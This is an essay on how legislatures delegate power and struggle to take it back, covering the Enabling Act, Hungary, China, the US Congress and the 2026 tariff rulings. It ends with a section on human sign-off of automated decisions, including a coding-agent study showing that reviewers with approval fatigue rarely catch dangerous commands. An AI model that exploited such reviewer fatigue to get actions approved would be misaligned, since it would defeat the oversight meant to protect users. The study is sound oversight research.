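Most members of the House of Lords hold their seats for life, so a government can do little to punish them for blocking a bill. Members of many other assemblies, however, owe their seats to the people they are supposed to control. Such an assembly may never take power back, even if it has a clear legal right to do so, a procedure for doing it and enough votes.

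### How a principal comes to depend on its delegate

The dependence usually begins with the choice of candidates. A party leader who decides who may stand can leave out likely rebels, and those who are elected know the leader will decide again before the next election. Between elections, the leader can reward loyal members with ministries or committee posts. A government that controls the agenda can keep a motion to revoke its powers from reaching a vote, much like the monarch in Hobbes who alone could summon the people. If ministers are also the main source of information about an emergency, members who suspect it has ended may be unable to prove it. A ruler who commands the police and the army can frighten members before a vote or ignore the result.

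Dependence can keep a grant of power in place even when most members want to end it. Suppose a member would gain 10 from a successful vote to revoke, but would lose 50, mostly in career prospects, by supporting a failed one. Voting to revoke is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above five in six. If all members expect the others to stay loyal, none will vote to revoke. The same members might all do so a week later if something convinced them that the others would too.

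A majority may also leave a government's powers alone because it agrees with the government. Such agreement is normal in a parliamentary system, where ministers and the majority depend on each other. To show that members held back because they depended on the government, one needs some evidence that they would have acted differently if their seats had been safe.

### The German Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, gave Adolf Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. Under *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, as reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, this power would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's.

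The Enabling Act amended the constitution, so two-thirds of the deputies had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. It passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*, the Nazis' paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, had massed around the building. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* reports that the government had kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from their seats. Morsey's document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) adds that the governing parties had changed the rules so that absent deputies could count as present. The change proved unnecessary because the other 94 Social Democrats attended.

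If all 107 excluded deputies had attended and voted no, the act would still have received 69% of the vote. Without the votes of the 72 deputies from the Centre, a Catholic party, it would have received less than 58%. Hitler won the Centre over with promises and broke most of them, including a promise to create a Reichstag committee to monitor the new laws. Joseph Ersing, a Centre deputy, told an inquiry in 1947 that the party had taken comfort from a cabinet with only four Nazis and had expected immediate violence if it refused. Reinhold Maier, a liberal who also voted yes, said the only question that day was whether any parliament would survive, even a powerless one, from which deputies might later recover some strength.

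The Reichstag survived, but by the end of 1933 the Nazi party was the only party left. Repeal of the Enabling Act was still formally possible. Franz Albrecht Medicus, an Interior Ministry official, had written that an ordinary law could repeal it, without a two-thirds majority. Looking back in 1944, a German jurist thought this opinion had been correct and that it showed how much had changed since.

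The Enabling Act's first expiry date caused officials some embarrassment. Morsey prints a letter of January 1937 in which Kritzinger, of the Justice Ministry, objected that asking the Reichstag for a new authorisation would imply that it stood above Hitler. He also thought the cabinet could legally renew its own powers, because a law of 1934 allowed it to make constitutional law. Hitler preferred a vote, mainly for its effect abroad. The Reichstag unanimously extended the act to 1 April 1941.

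On 30 January 1939 Hitler asked for a further extension of the Enabling Act, to 10 May 1943. Officials drafted the law and the Reichstag passed it on the same day. In 1943 he did not convene the Reichstag. One official suggested letting the act lapse, since few people apart from lawyers remembered that the government's laws rested on it. Hitler instead decreed that the powers would continue, and reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm them later. The Allies repealed the act in September 1945. Morsey reproduces a count showing that the cabinet had made 986 laws since March 1933 and the Reichstag seven, including the two extensions.

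### Hungary's Authorisation Act

In March 2020 Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" because of the coronavirus. Under Hungary's constitution, the government's emergency decrees would lapse after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend them. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) let the government keep them in force until the state of danger ended, and the government would decide when that was. It also let the government override existing laws by decree, and suspended by-elections. Gorondi (2020) reports in *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* that the bill needed 133 votes and passed by 137 to 53.

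Section 3 of the act allowed parliament to withdraw the authorisation early, and the government cited this clause in response to critics. The Hungarian Embassy in Oslo's *Q&A on the Hungarian Coronavirus Act* argued that the act had increased parliament's power, since parliament could revoke the authorisation at any time, in general or for specific measures. The justice minister, Judit Varga, told German television that this was "unique in Europe", according to the Hungarian Government's *Justice Minister Judit Varga to German public service broadcaster ARD*.

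Lawyers disagreed about how effective the clause was. Imre Vörös, a former constitutional judge, argued that parliament could repeal the act only with the government's consent, because section 8 tied repeal to the end of the state of danger. Dániel Karsai replied in *Can Parliament Exercise Effective Control over the Emergency Legislation?* (Verfassungsblog, 2020) that parliament could amend section 8 like any other law and could cancel individual decrees by a simple majority once it had withdrawn the authorisation behind them. According to another Verfassungsblog article (2020), taking back the power to override laws would require a two-thirds majority.

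Karsai nevertheless dismissed the minister's argument as "completely without relevance and weight", because Orbán's party, Fidesz, had a solid majority that would never use the clause. A defender of the act could answer that governing majorities everywhere tend to support their governments, but the act also changed what happened if parliament did nothing. Decrees that would have ended under the 15-day rule without a vote to keep them now continued unless members voted against their own leaders. When parliament's approval is necessary, even a docile majority has to hold a debate, in which the opposition can ask questions.

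Hungary's parliament voted by 192 to none on 16 June 2020 to withdraw the powers it had delegated to the government, RFE/RL reported. In *Act LVII of 2020 terminating the state of danger*, parliament "calls on" the government to end the state of danger. The repeal took effect only once the government had done so, which let the government choose when parliament took its power back.

The state of danger ended on 18 June, but a second law kept much of the power the government had gained. Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020), written with three other Hungarian organisations, explains that the government could declare a "state of medical crisis" for six months and extend it indefinitely. Decrees made under it needed no approval from parliament, even after 15 days. The law also permanently gave the government the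 power to override legislation in any future state of danger. However, it restored suspended political rights, and in a medical crisis the government still had to meet the ordinary constitutional tests for restricting rights.

The government declared a new state of danger that November, and parliament passed another authorisation with the same withdrawal clause. In 2022 the government changed its justification to the war in Ukraine. Later constitutional amendments required parliament to authorise the government before it could override laws. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called this safeguard "largely illusory" while the government had a stable two-thirds majority. In February 2026 the government used a decree to stop court cases that local councils, including Budapest's, had brought over payments to the state.

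Voters then replaced the majority in the 2026 election, giving the opposition party Tisza enough seats to change the constitution. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) recounts that Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May because about 160 decrees would otherwise lapse at once. The outgoing government refused, and the new parliament used its first sitting to turn the decrees into law. The state of danger ended on 14 May. After six years of rule by decree, even the government's opponents could not do without the decrees straight away. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026), Magyar's government has also extended a separate migration emergency, introduced in 2016, to the end of the year without grounds.

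In both countries the assembly kept a legal right that its majority would not use against the government, but the two cases have little else in common. Hitler's government locked up opponents and abolished their parties, so no later election could give the Reichstag an independent majority. Hungary's opposition members voted openly against the act and kept their seats, and general elections continued. Fidesz had brought many state institutions under its influence, as PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* describes, but it still lost power in an election.

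### China's National People's Congress

China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to remove the president, the premier and other ministers. Its nearly 3,000 deputies normally meet for a week or two each year. Provincial congresses elect most of them, and the Communist Party controls the nominations. Party leaders also approve important bills in advance. When the Party's leaders turned against President Liu Shaoqi in the 1960s, a Party committee stripped him of his posts. The congress, which had the legal power to dismiss him, did not meet between 1965 and 1975.

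The full congress has never rejected a bill or report put before it, but deputies have sometimes registered considerable dissent.

| Year | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Building the Three Gorges Dam | 1,767 | 177 | 664 |
| 2007 | Property law | 2,799 | 52 | 37 |
| 2013 | Report of the Supreme People's Court | 2,218 | 605 | 120 |
| 2018 | Ending the limit on presidential terms | 2,958 | 2 | 3 |
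| 2020 | Security legislation for Hong Kong | 2,878 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | A third term for President Xi Jinping | 2,952 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | Law on the State Council, China's cabinet | 2,883 | 8 | 9 |

Almost a third of the deputies who voted on the dam declined to support it, and a quarter declined to support the court's report. Almost none dissented in the later votes. The Party may have become stricter with deputies, but the votes were also on different questions, and opposing Xi's re-election was far more dangerous than criticising judges.

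Much of the argument over Chinese laws takes place before the congress votes. A law professor's public attack helped delay the property law, which didn't reach the floor until 2007. Rory Truex's *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020) compares when laws passed under President Hu Jintao with the dates in official legislative plans, and finds that 48% missed the planned period and about 12% took more than ten years. A nearly unanimous vote can therefore follow a long dispute. But ministries do much of the obstructing, so the delays are better evidence of bargaining within the government than of deputies controlling it.

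The smaller Standing Committee, which passes most laws, has occasionally refused. In April 1999 a bill to introduce a fuel tax received 77 votes from a committee of 154, one short of the required majority. The bill passed six months later.

Truex's earlier study, *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), compared the companies of business executives who held seats with others that had similar finances before the 2008 congress. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points a year to a company's stock returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin, mostly because it improved the company's reputation. Executives who profit this much from their seats have good reason not to annoy the people who control nominations.

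An experiment in Vietnam, another one-party state, offers more direct evidence of such caution. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, arranged for a website to publish the records of randomly chosen members of the national assembly. On average this didn't change how they questioned ministers, but in provinces with more internet users, the members whose records appeared online took less part in questioning and were less likely to be re-elected. Publicity can make legislators more independent when voters decide their future, but these members had more to fear from the Party than from voters.

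### Assemblies that came to life

For decades the Soviet Union's legislature, the Supreme Soviet, met for a few days a year and voted unanimously. It had the formal power to appoint the government but in practice approved the Communist Party's list. In March 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let voters in many districts choose between candidates in elections to a new Congress of People's Deputies. Dozens of senior Party officials lost, including some who ran unopposed but lost because enough voters crossed out their names.

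The congress elected a new Supreme Soviet from among its members, and that summer the Supreme Soviet rejected several of the prime minister's nominees for minister. Most deputies still belonged to the Party, but many now needed voters' support to keep their seats. In 1990 the congress removed the Party's guaranteed leading role from the constitution. The formal power to approve ministers had existed all along, and deputies began to use it once their careers depended less on the people they were judging. However, Gorbachev had also created longer sessions and working committees and encouraged deputies to speak up, which may also have contributed to the change.

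An independent assembly still needs others to obey it. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament. The constitution gave him no power to do this and provided that a president who tried would lose office. The parliament declared his powers at an end and swore in the vice-president in his place. On 4 October the army shelled the parliament building, and Yeltsin stayed in office.

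South Korea's National Assembly had better luck in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent troops to the assembly. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of all 300 members asked. Within hours, 190 members, including 18 from his own party, got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

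### What a unanimous vote proves

The Korean vote was as unanimous as the Reichstag's in 1937. Unanimity is informative mainly when the assembly is large. If each of the 2,952 deputies who voted on Xi's third term had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opposing it, there would have been about a 5% chance that none did. Unanimity in an assembly of that size shows that hardly any deputies were prepared to vote no, but it doesn't show whether they agreed, were afraid or had already won their concessions.

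Who was missing from these votes also matters. In Seoul, 110 members did not vote, many of them the president's allies. By 1937 the Reichstag contained no parties but the Nazis, so its unanimity is evidence of who was allowed to sit there. Hungary's parliament voted 192 to none in June 2020, after the government had decided to give up the powers and prepared a replacement for them.

Scattered dissenting votes are weak evidence of a legislature's independence, because a ruler can tolerate dissent that changes nothing. The 664 abstentions on the Three Gorges Dam were a remarkable protest, but construction went ahead. The fuel-tax vote of 1999 is better evidence because the government lost, even though far fewer members dissented.

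## Power that is easier to give than to recover: the US Congress

South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, and the president had no right to refuse. The US Congress usually has to pass a law to take back power it has given the president. The president can veto that law, so a majority vote in Congress may not be enough to recover the power.

Lawyers call the difficulty of recovering delegated power the retrieval problem. If every member votes, Congress can delegate power with 218 of the 435 representatives, 51 of the 100 senators and a president willing to sign. Recovering it over a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the president can keep the power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. The filibuster narrows the gap in the Senate, where in practice most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but does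 not affect the House.

Presidents can veto the repeal of any law, including the laws that delegate power to them. It is as if a donor needed the attorney's signature to cancel a power of attorney. A new president may be no more willing to sign a repeal than the old one, because he has inherited the power.

### How Congress lost its veto

For much of the twentieth century, Congress avoided this problem with legislative vetoes, which a majority in both houses, or sometimes in only one, could use without the president's agreement. In 1975 the House used one against Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge had suspended his deportation because deportation would cause him hardship. The House cancelled the suspension, along with five others.

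In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had in effect been making law, which the Constitution allows only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the president. The court struck down the House's veto but left in place the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich, 2026) describes that power as having survived "supercharged". Congress had granted many other powers on the condition that it could cancel particular uses of them, and after the ruling presidents and their officials held those powers without that condition.

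One law Congress had to change was the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in many other laws. Under the original act, the two houses could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An emergency also ends after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone.

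As a result, many emergencies last a long time. One law they activate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block or regulate transactions with foreigners. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under this act are still in force. The oldest began with the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

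Congressional committees kept some of their influence after *Chadha* through informal agreements. In 1984 President Reagan objected to clauses in a funding law that required NASA to get committees' approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would remove both the clauses and NASA's permission to exceed the limits, so NASA would need a new law each time it wanted to exceed them. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then promised the committees in a letter that NASA would not exceed the limits without their approval.

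No court would have enforced Beggs's promise, but NASA had to ask the same committees for money every year. Congress has since enacted hundreds of clauses requiring committee approval. Agencies usually comply with them, even though presidents often declare them unconstitutional when signing the laws. But such agreements depend on an agency's need for the committees' goodwill, and they give Congress less control over a president pursuing one of his main policies.

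### The votes on the Canada tariffs

On 1 February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over drugs entering the United States from Canada. He imposed a 25% tariff on most Canadian imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which no president had used for tariffs before.

The National Emergencies Act lets opponents of an emergency force a vote on ending it, and senators cannot filibuster the resolution. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canadian emergency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), four Republicans joined all 47 Democrats. Overriding a veto would have taken 66 of those 99 votes. Newsday reported that the same four Republicans helped pass a second resolution on Canada in October.

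In the House, Republican leaders prevented a vote for almost a year. The Democrat Gregory Meeks introduced H.J. Res. 72, a resolution to end the emergency, on 6 March 2025. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to deal with such a resolution before it goes to the full House. Within days, the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose, so the deadline never arrived. The House later extended the block.

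On 10 February 2026 the leaders asked for a new block on tariff votes until 31 July, according to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). A few Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat it. The next day the House passed Meeks's resolution by 219 to 211, with six Republicans in favour and one Democrat against. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast, which would have been 287 of those 430, so supporters were 68 votes short.

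It is hard to tell from this vote how many members wanted the tariffs to end. Trump warned that Republicans who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come Election time", according to an article republished by Rep. Neal's office (2026). Some opponents of the tariffs may have decided not to risk supporting a resolution he was certain to veto. Other members may have voted for it because it was unlikely to take effect, and might have refused to override the veto.

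The Senate received H.J. Res. 72 on 12 February and sent it to its Finance Committee. Eight days later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs. By June the resolution had gone no further, according to Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*. Both houses had voted to end the same emergency, but ten months apart and on different resolutions. A resolution goes to the president only if both houses pass the same one, so Trump never had to veto one. Recovering power can therefore be harder than the two-thirds requirement suggests, because a president's allies may stop a measure before it reaches him.

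### The Supreme Court's disagreement about recovery

Small businesses and twelve states sued over the IEEPA tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not usually include a power to tax, and that Congress explicitly mentions duties when it delegates power over tariffs.

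Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show that Congress clearly authorized powers of great economic and political significance. Roberts pointed out that on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

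In a separate opinion, Gorsuch compared the president to an agent acting for a private principal. Courts have long read powers of attorney strictly. In an 1827 English case, the court ruled that an agent with broad authority to manage someone's affairs could not accept debts in that person's name, because the document didn't expressly allow it. Gorsuch thought Congress needs this strict reading even more than a private principal does, because the principal can withdraw an agent's authority, while a power that a court reads into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

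His argument is strongest as a comparison of two mistakes a court can make. If it reads a statute too narrowly, Congress can grant the missing power by an ordinary majority, and the president will be glad to sign the bill. Correcting a reading that is too broad may take two-thirds of both houses, because the president can veto the bill. That is a good reason to favour the narrow reading when the text is unclear. The argument is weaker when the country needs the power urgently and a divided Congress cannot agree to grant it.

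Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, answered that Congress "is not a helpless bystander". Either house can refuse to approve the money that the executive needs to administer the tariffs. Congress can also hold up legislation, and the Senate can delay appointments, until the president gives way. Kavanaugh therefore rejected the claim that limiting the tariffs required two-thirds of both houses. His examples of Congress restricting presidential power included the 1973 amendment that cut off funds for fighting in Indochina.

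However, control of spending is less useful against tariffs than against a war. Tariffs bring in far more money than they cost to collect. Congress could refuse to pay customs officers, but those officers also inspect cargo and look for drugs, so many members who dislike the tariffs would be reluctant to do it.

The ruling stopped the collection of the tariffs but did not settle whether or how the government should refund the billions of dollars it had already received.

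### Which powers are hardest to recover

Some delegated powers are harder for Congress to take back than others. Diedrich classifies delegations by whether the delegate can veto a law taking the power back and whether Congress has another way to stop the delegate from using it.

| Kind of delegation | Example | Prospects for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| To the president or an official he can dismiss at will, with no mitigating feature | IEEPA; the interior secretary's power to make rules for public land | Worst, because the president can veto the recovery of his own power |
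| To an independent agency | The commission that reviews mine-safety cases | Better, because the president has less control over the agency and less to lose |
| With a legislative veto | Suspending deportations, before *Chadha* | Better, because a majority could cancel each use |
| With an automatic end | Temporary tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act | Better, because each use ends without a vote |
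| Dependent on funding | Programmes that need new money from Congress | Better, because a veto cannot produce the money |
| To someone without a veto | The Congressional Budget Office, courts, states | No retrieval problem of this kind |

Diedrich does not rank the middle four kinds against one another. Two of them are less useful than they look, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha* and Diedrich, writing before the tariff ruling, expected the Court to let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. A president may still veto a law that takes power from a court or a state, as in the last row, but he would not be protecting his own power.

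Diedrich proposes that courts use this classification when deciding whether a delegation is constitutional. They would consider how hard the power would be to recover, alongside factors such as how precisely Congress defined it. On this view, an automatic time limit should count considerably in a law's favour, but a right to end an emergency by joint resolution should count for nothing, because the president who declared the emergency can veto the resolution.

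### Powers that Congress has recovered

Gorsuch's claim that recovery is almost impossible has critics. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) gives several examples of Congress taking power back. The table compares three of them with the votes on Canada. The figures in brackets are the votes needed to override a veto at the same turnout.

| Measure | House | Senate |
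|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | 388–5 (262) | Passed without a recorded count |
| End of the COVID-19 emergency, 2023 | 229–197 (284) | 68–23 (61) |
| Defence act repealing two Iraq war authorisations, 2025 | 312–112 (283) | 77–20 (65) |
| Separate resolutions on the Canada emergency, 2025 and 2026 | 219–211 (287) | 51–48 (66) |

In 1970, President Nixon used a Civil War-era law to justify paying for military action in Cambodia. The Senate then began to catalogue the emergency powers that Congress had given presidents and never taken back. After several years, this work led to the National Emergencies Act, which President Ford signed. The act ended four emergencies and suspended the powers that depended on them, but it didn't repeal most of those powers, and a later president could reactivate them by declaring a new emergency. When Congress accepted this arrangement, it could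 still end an emergency without the president's consent.

In 2023 President Biden could have blocked the resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency with a veto, because the House vote was 55 short of two-thirds. He signed it, but he had already announced that he would end the emergency a month later. The votes to repeal the 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorisations were large enough to override a veto, but members were voting on the whole annual defence act, and many would have supported it without the repeal. Trump also lost little by giving up such old authorisations.

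In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. The emergency also weakened Congress's control of spending, because Trump had used it to move defence money to the wall after Congress refused to provide all the funds he wanted.

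Dreeben and colleagues' best evidence concerns spending limits that a president disliked but accepted. In 2011 Congress restricted the transfer of prisoners from Guantanamo Bay in a wider funding bill. President Obama objected that this interfered with his authority over foreign affairs, but he signed the bill to avoid a lapse in government funding. Congress therefore constrained him without needing the two-thirds vote in each house required to override a veto.

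Using funding to limit a president is less reliable when the president is prepared to let funding lapse or to evade the limits. In the 1980s Congress barred the Reagan administration from using appropriated money to support the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Officials secretly funded the contras with profits from arms sales to Iran. In 2026 Democrats refused to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on immigration enforcement. The department's funding lapsed for 76 days, and Dreeben and colleagues acknowledge that the law ending the dispute did not contain the limits.

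The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a stronger example than most of theirs, though it concerned powers that presidents claimed under the Constitution as well as powers Congress had delegated. The House overrode Nixon's veto by 284 to 135 and the Senate by 75 to 18. One clause allowed Congress to order troops out of a conflict by concurrent resolution, but *Chadha* has made that clause's constitutionality very doubtful.

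In June 2026 both houses passed a resolution against the war in Iran. Global News' *U.S. Senate votes to block military action against Iran for 1st time* (2026) describes the resolution as largely symbolic. Trump berated Republican senators for allowing the vote. The day after the resolution passed, the Senate rejected a nearly identical one, according to *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). Bill Cassidy, one of the four Republicans who had supported the first resolution, voted against the second after a briefing at the White House.

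These cases show that "almost impossible" is too strong a general description of recovery. But in most of them the president had little use for the power, or Congress attached a spending limit to a bill he needed. In none of Dreeben and colleagues' examples did Congress take back a revenue-raising power that the president was using for one of his main policies, so the examples are more persuasive about Guantanamo than about tariffs.

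They also object that judges are badly placed to predict whether Congress could recover a power, since that depends on politics and may change after an election. Gorsuch could reply that the two-thirds requirement doesn't change. But it applies to almost every power that Congress has delegated to a president, so a judge cannot use it alone to decide which delegations deserve more suspicion. Judges could use Diedrich's classification to distinguish them without predicting votes, because they can see from the text of a law whether it contains a time limit.

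### A tariff that expired and the tariffs that replaced it

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a president to impose tariffs of up to 15% to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The tariffs end after 150 days unless Congress passes a law to extend them. On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump used section 122 to impose a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, with some exceptions. It took effect on 24 February, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026).

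Textiles and Trade (2026), a trade blog, notes that section 122 provides no fast procedure for extending or ending such a tariff. For the first 150 days this helps the president, because opponents have to pass an ordinary bill and overcome his veto to end the tariff. After that it helps the opponents, who can block an extension with a majority in either house or a filibuster in the Senate. Congress did not extend the tariff, and it expired on 24 July 2026, according to Shapiro's *What Is Section 122?*

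The time limit ended the tariff, but by then the president was using other laws. New tariffs under section 301 of the same act began the day the old one ended, as part of an action over forced labour covering 60 economies, according to TariffsAPI's *The Section 122 reciprocal surcharge ends July 24* (2026). The law firm Steptoe (2026) puts the rate for affected Canadian goods at 10%.

On 20 July Trump had also announced tariffs of 50% on some Canadian goods, to start on 19 August, under section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930. No president had used this section to impose tariffs before. White & Case's *Trump administration imposes 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products* (2026) estimates that the tariffs covered about $20 billion of imports a year, or roughly 5% of what the United States buys from Canada.

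Section 338 tariffs have no automatic expiry, as the National Law Review's *First-Ever Section 338 Tariffs* (2026) points out. They also do not depend on a declared emergency, so opponents cannot use the National Emergencies Act against them. As a result, individual senators lost their ability to force a vote, Everett reports in *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, planned a bill against the new tariffs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Schumer to introduce U.S. bill targeting Trump’s latest tariffs on Canada* (2026). Unlike the earlier resolutions, an ordinary bill reaches a vote only if the Senate's leaders schedule it or its supporters find another way to bring it up.

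Kavanaugh had named sections 122, 301 and 338 in his dissent and predicted that the ruling might not greatly restrict presidents' power over tariffs. He was largely right that other laws were available, though each has limits that the government's reading of IEEPA lacked. Section 338 caps the rate at 50%, and section 301 requires an investigation. The president could therefore still impose tariffs after the ruling and the expiry of section 122, but he had to use laws with more limits.

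Disuse can also cast more doubt on one power than on another. Roberts thought it telling that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in half a century. Kavanaugh replied that Congress had not designed the act as a "use-it-or-lose-it" source of authority. Section 338 had gone unused for tariffs for 96 years, but it expressly authorises duties, so its disuse gives a court less reason to doubt that the power exists.

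### Making Congress's approval necessary

The Article One Act would give emergencies a time limit similar to the one in section 122. Mike Lee, a Republican senator, introduced it in 2019 after Trump declared the border-wall emergency. Under the bill, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses voted to approve it, and the president would need their approval again to renew it each year. To keep an emergency in force, the president would therefore need a majority in both houses, whereas now one-third of either house is enough to sustain his veto.

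If such a rule had covered the Canadian emergency, the Senate could have ended it in 2025 by refusing to approve it. House leaders would have gained nothing by preventing a vote, because the emergency would have expired without one. But the 2019 bill kept the existing rules for emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, so it would not have required approval for this one. Presidents use IEEPA mainly for sanctions. Without that exception, Congress would have to vote every year on dozens of sanctions programmes, any of which might lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

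A time limit would also do little to check a president whose party controls both houses and approves whatever he declares, as Hungary's parliament did for Orbán.

A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2019, but Congress has not enacted it. A president can veto this bill, which would limit his emergency powers, just as he can veto other attempts to take back delegated power. Presidents might be most willing to sign such a bill shortly before leaving office, if they expect an opponent to succeed them.

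## Human approval of automated decisions

Many organisations apply a rule like the Article One Act's to software. A program may recommend refusing a loan or bombing a building, but the recommendation takes effect only if a person accepts it. This reviewer seems better placed than Congress, because they don't need to assemble a majority or override a veto, but their approval is a useful safeguard only if they can tell bad recommendations from good ones. In experiments, many reviewers cannot.

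A sign-off is usually meant to catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone. A reviewer may also have information the software lacks, such as that a claimant has just fallen ill. Some laws require a sign-off so that a named official answers for the decision, or so that the person affected can argue with a human being. A reviewer who catches no mistakes can still serve those two purposes, though a claimant gains little from arguing with an official who always approves the software's decisions.

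### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* warns that adding a person to an automated process is unlikely, on its own, to prevent harmful decisions. The reviewer needs enough time to react, the competence to question the output and real authority to change it.

A reviewer also needs information that the system did not supply. Someone who sees only the data the software used can check whether the recommendation follows from the data, but not whether the data are true. If a benefits file wrongly records that a claimant has a second income, a recommendation to refuse the claim will look correct however long the official studies the file. To find the error, the official would have to telephone the claimant or look at a payslip.

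Formal authority to overrule a system is of little use to a reviewer who expects to suffer for using it. The EDPS notes that operators may not overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. Suppose an official expects 10 units of trouble for overruling a correct recommendation but only 2 for accepting a wrong one, since colleagues would blame the software for the second mistake. An official who wants to minimise expected trouble will overrule only when more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. If both mistakes brought the same trouble, the threshold would be 50%.

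### Automation bias

Automation bias is a tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less carefully than one should. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green describes two mistakes that result: people fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Accepting advice is biased when people accept more than the evidence justifies. It can also be rational, as Aghion and Tirole's model showed, to approve what one cannot improve on.

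The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. The researchers showed them suggested classifications, supposedly from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified the mammogram correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

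Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Green reports that police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, while American judges regularly overrule software that recommends releasing defendants before trial. The judges' overrides raise detention rates, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to disagree more often therefore wouldn't necessarily help.

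Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, according to the research Green reviews. Explanations of the software's reasoning do not reliably help either, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Part of the difficulty is that organisations usually buy such software because it performs better than their staff, then ask those staff to find its mistakes.

### Permission requests from coding agents

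Some of the largest recent figures on human approval come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

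Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Plans are easier to understand than lines of code, and users see fewer of them. But users may reject a plan out of preference, so the difference does not show how well they detect danger.

Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

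Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only 6 of the 116 that the checker missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

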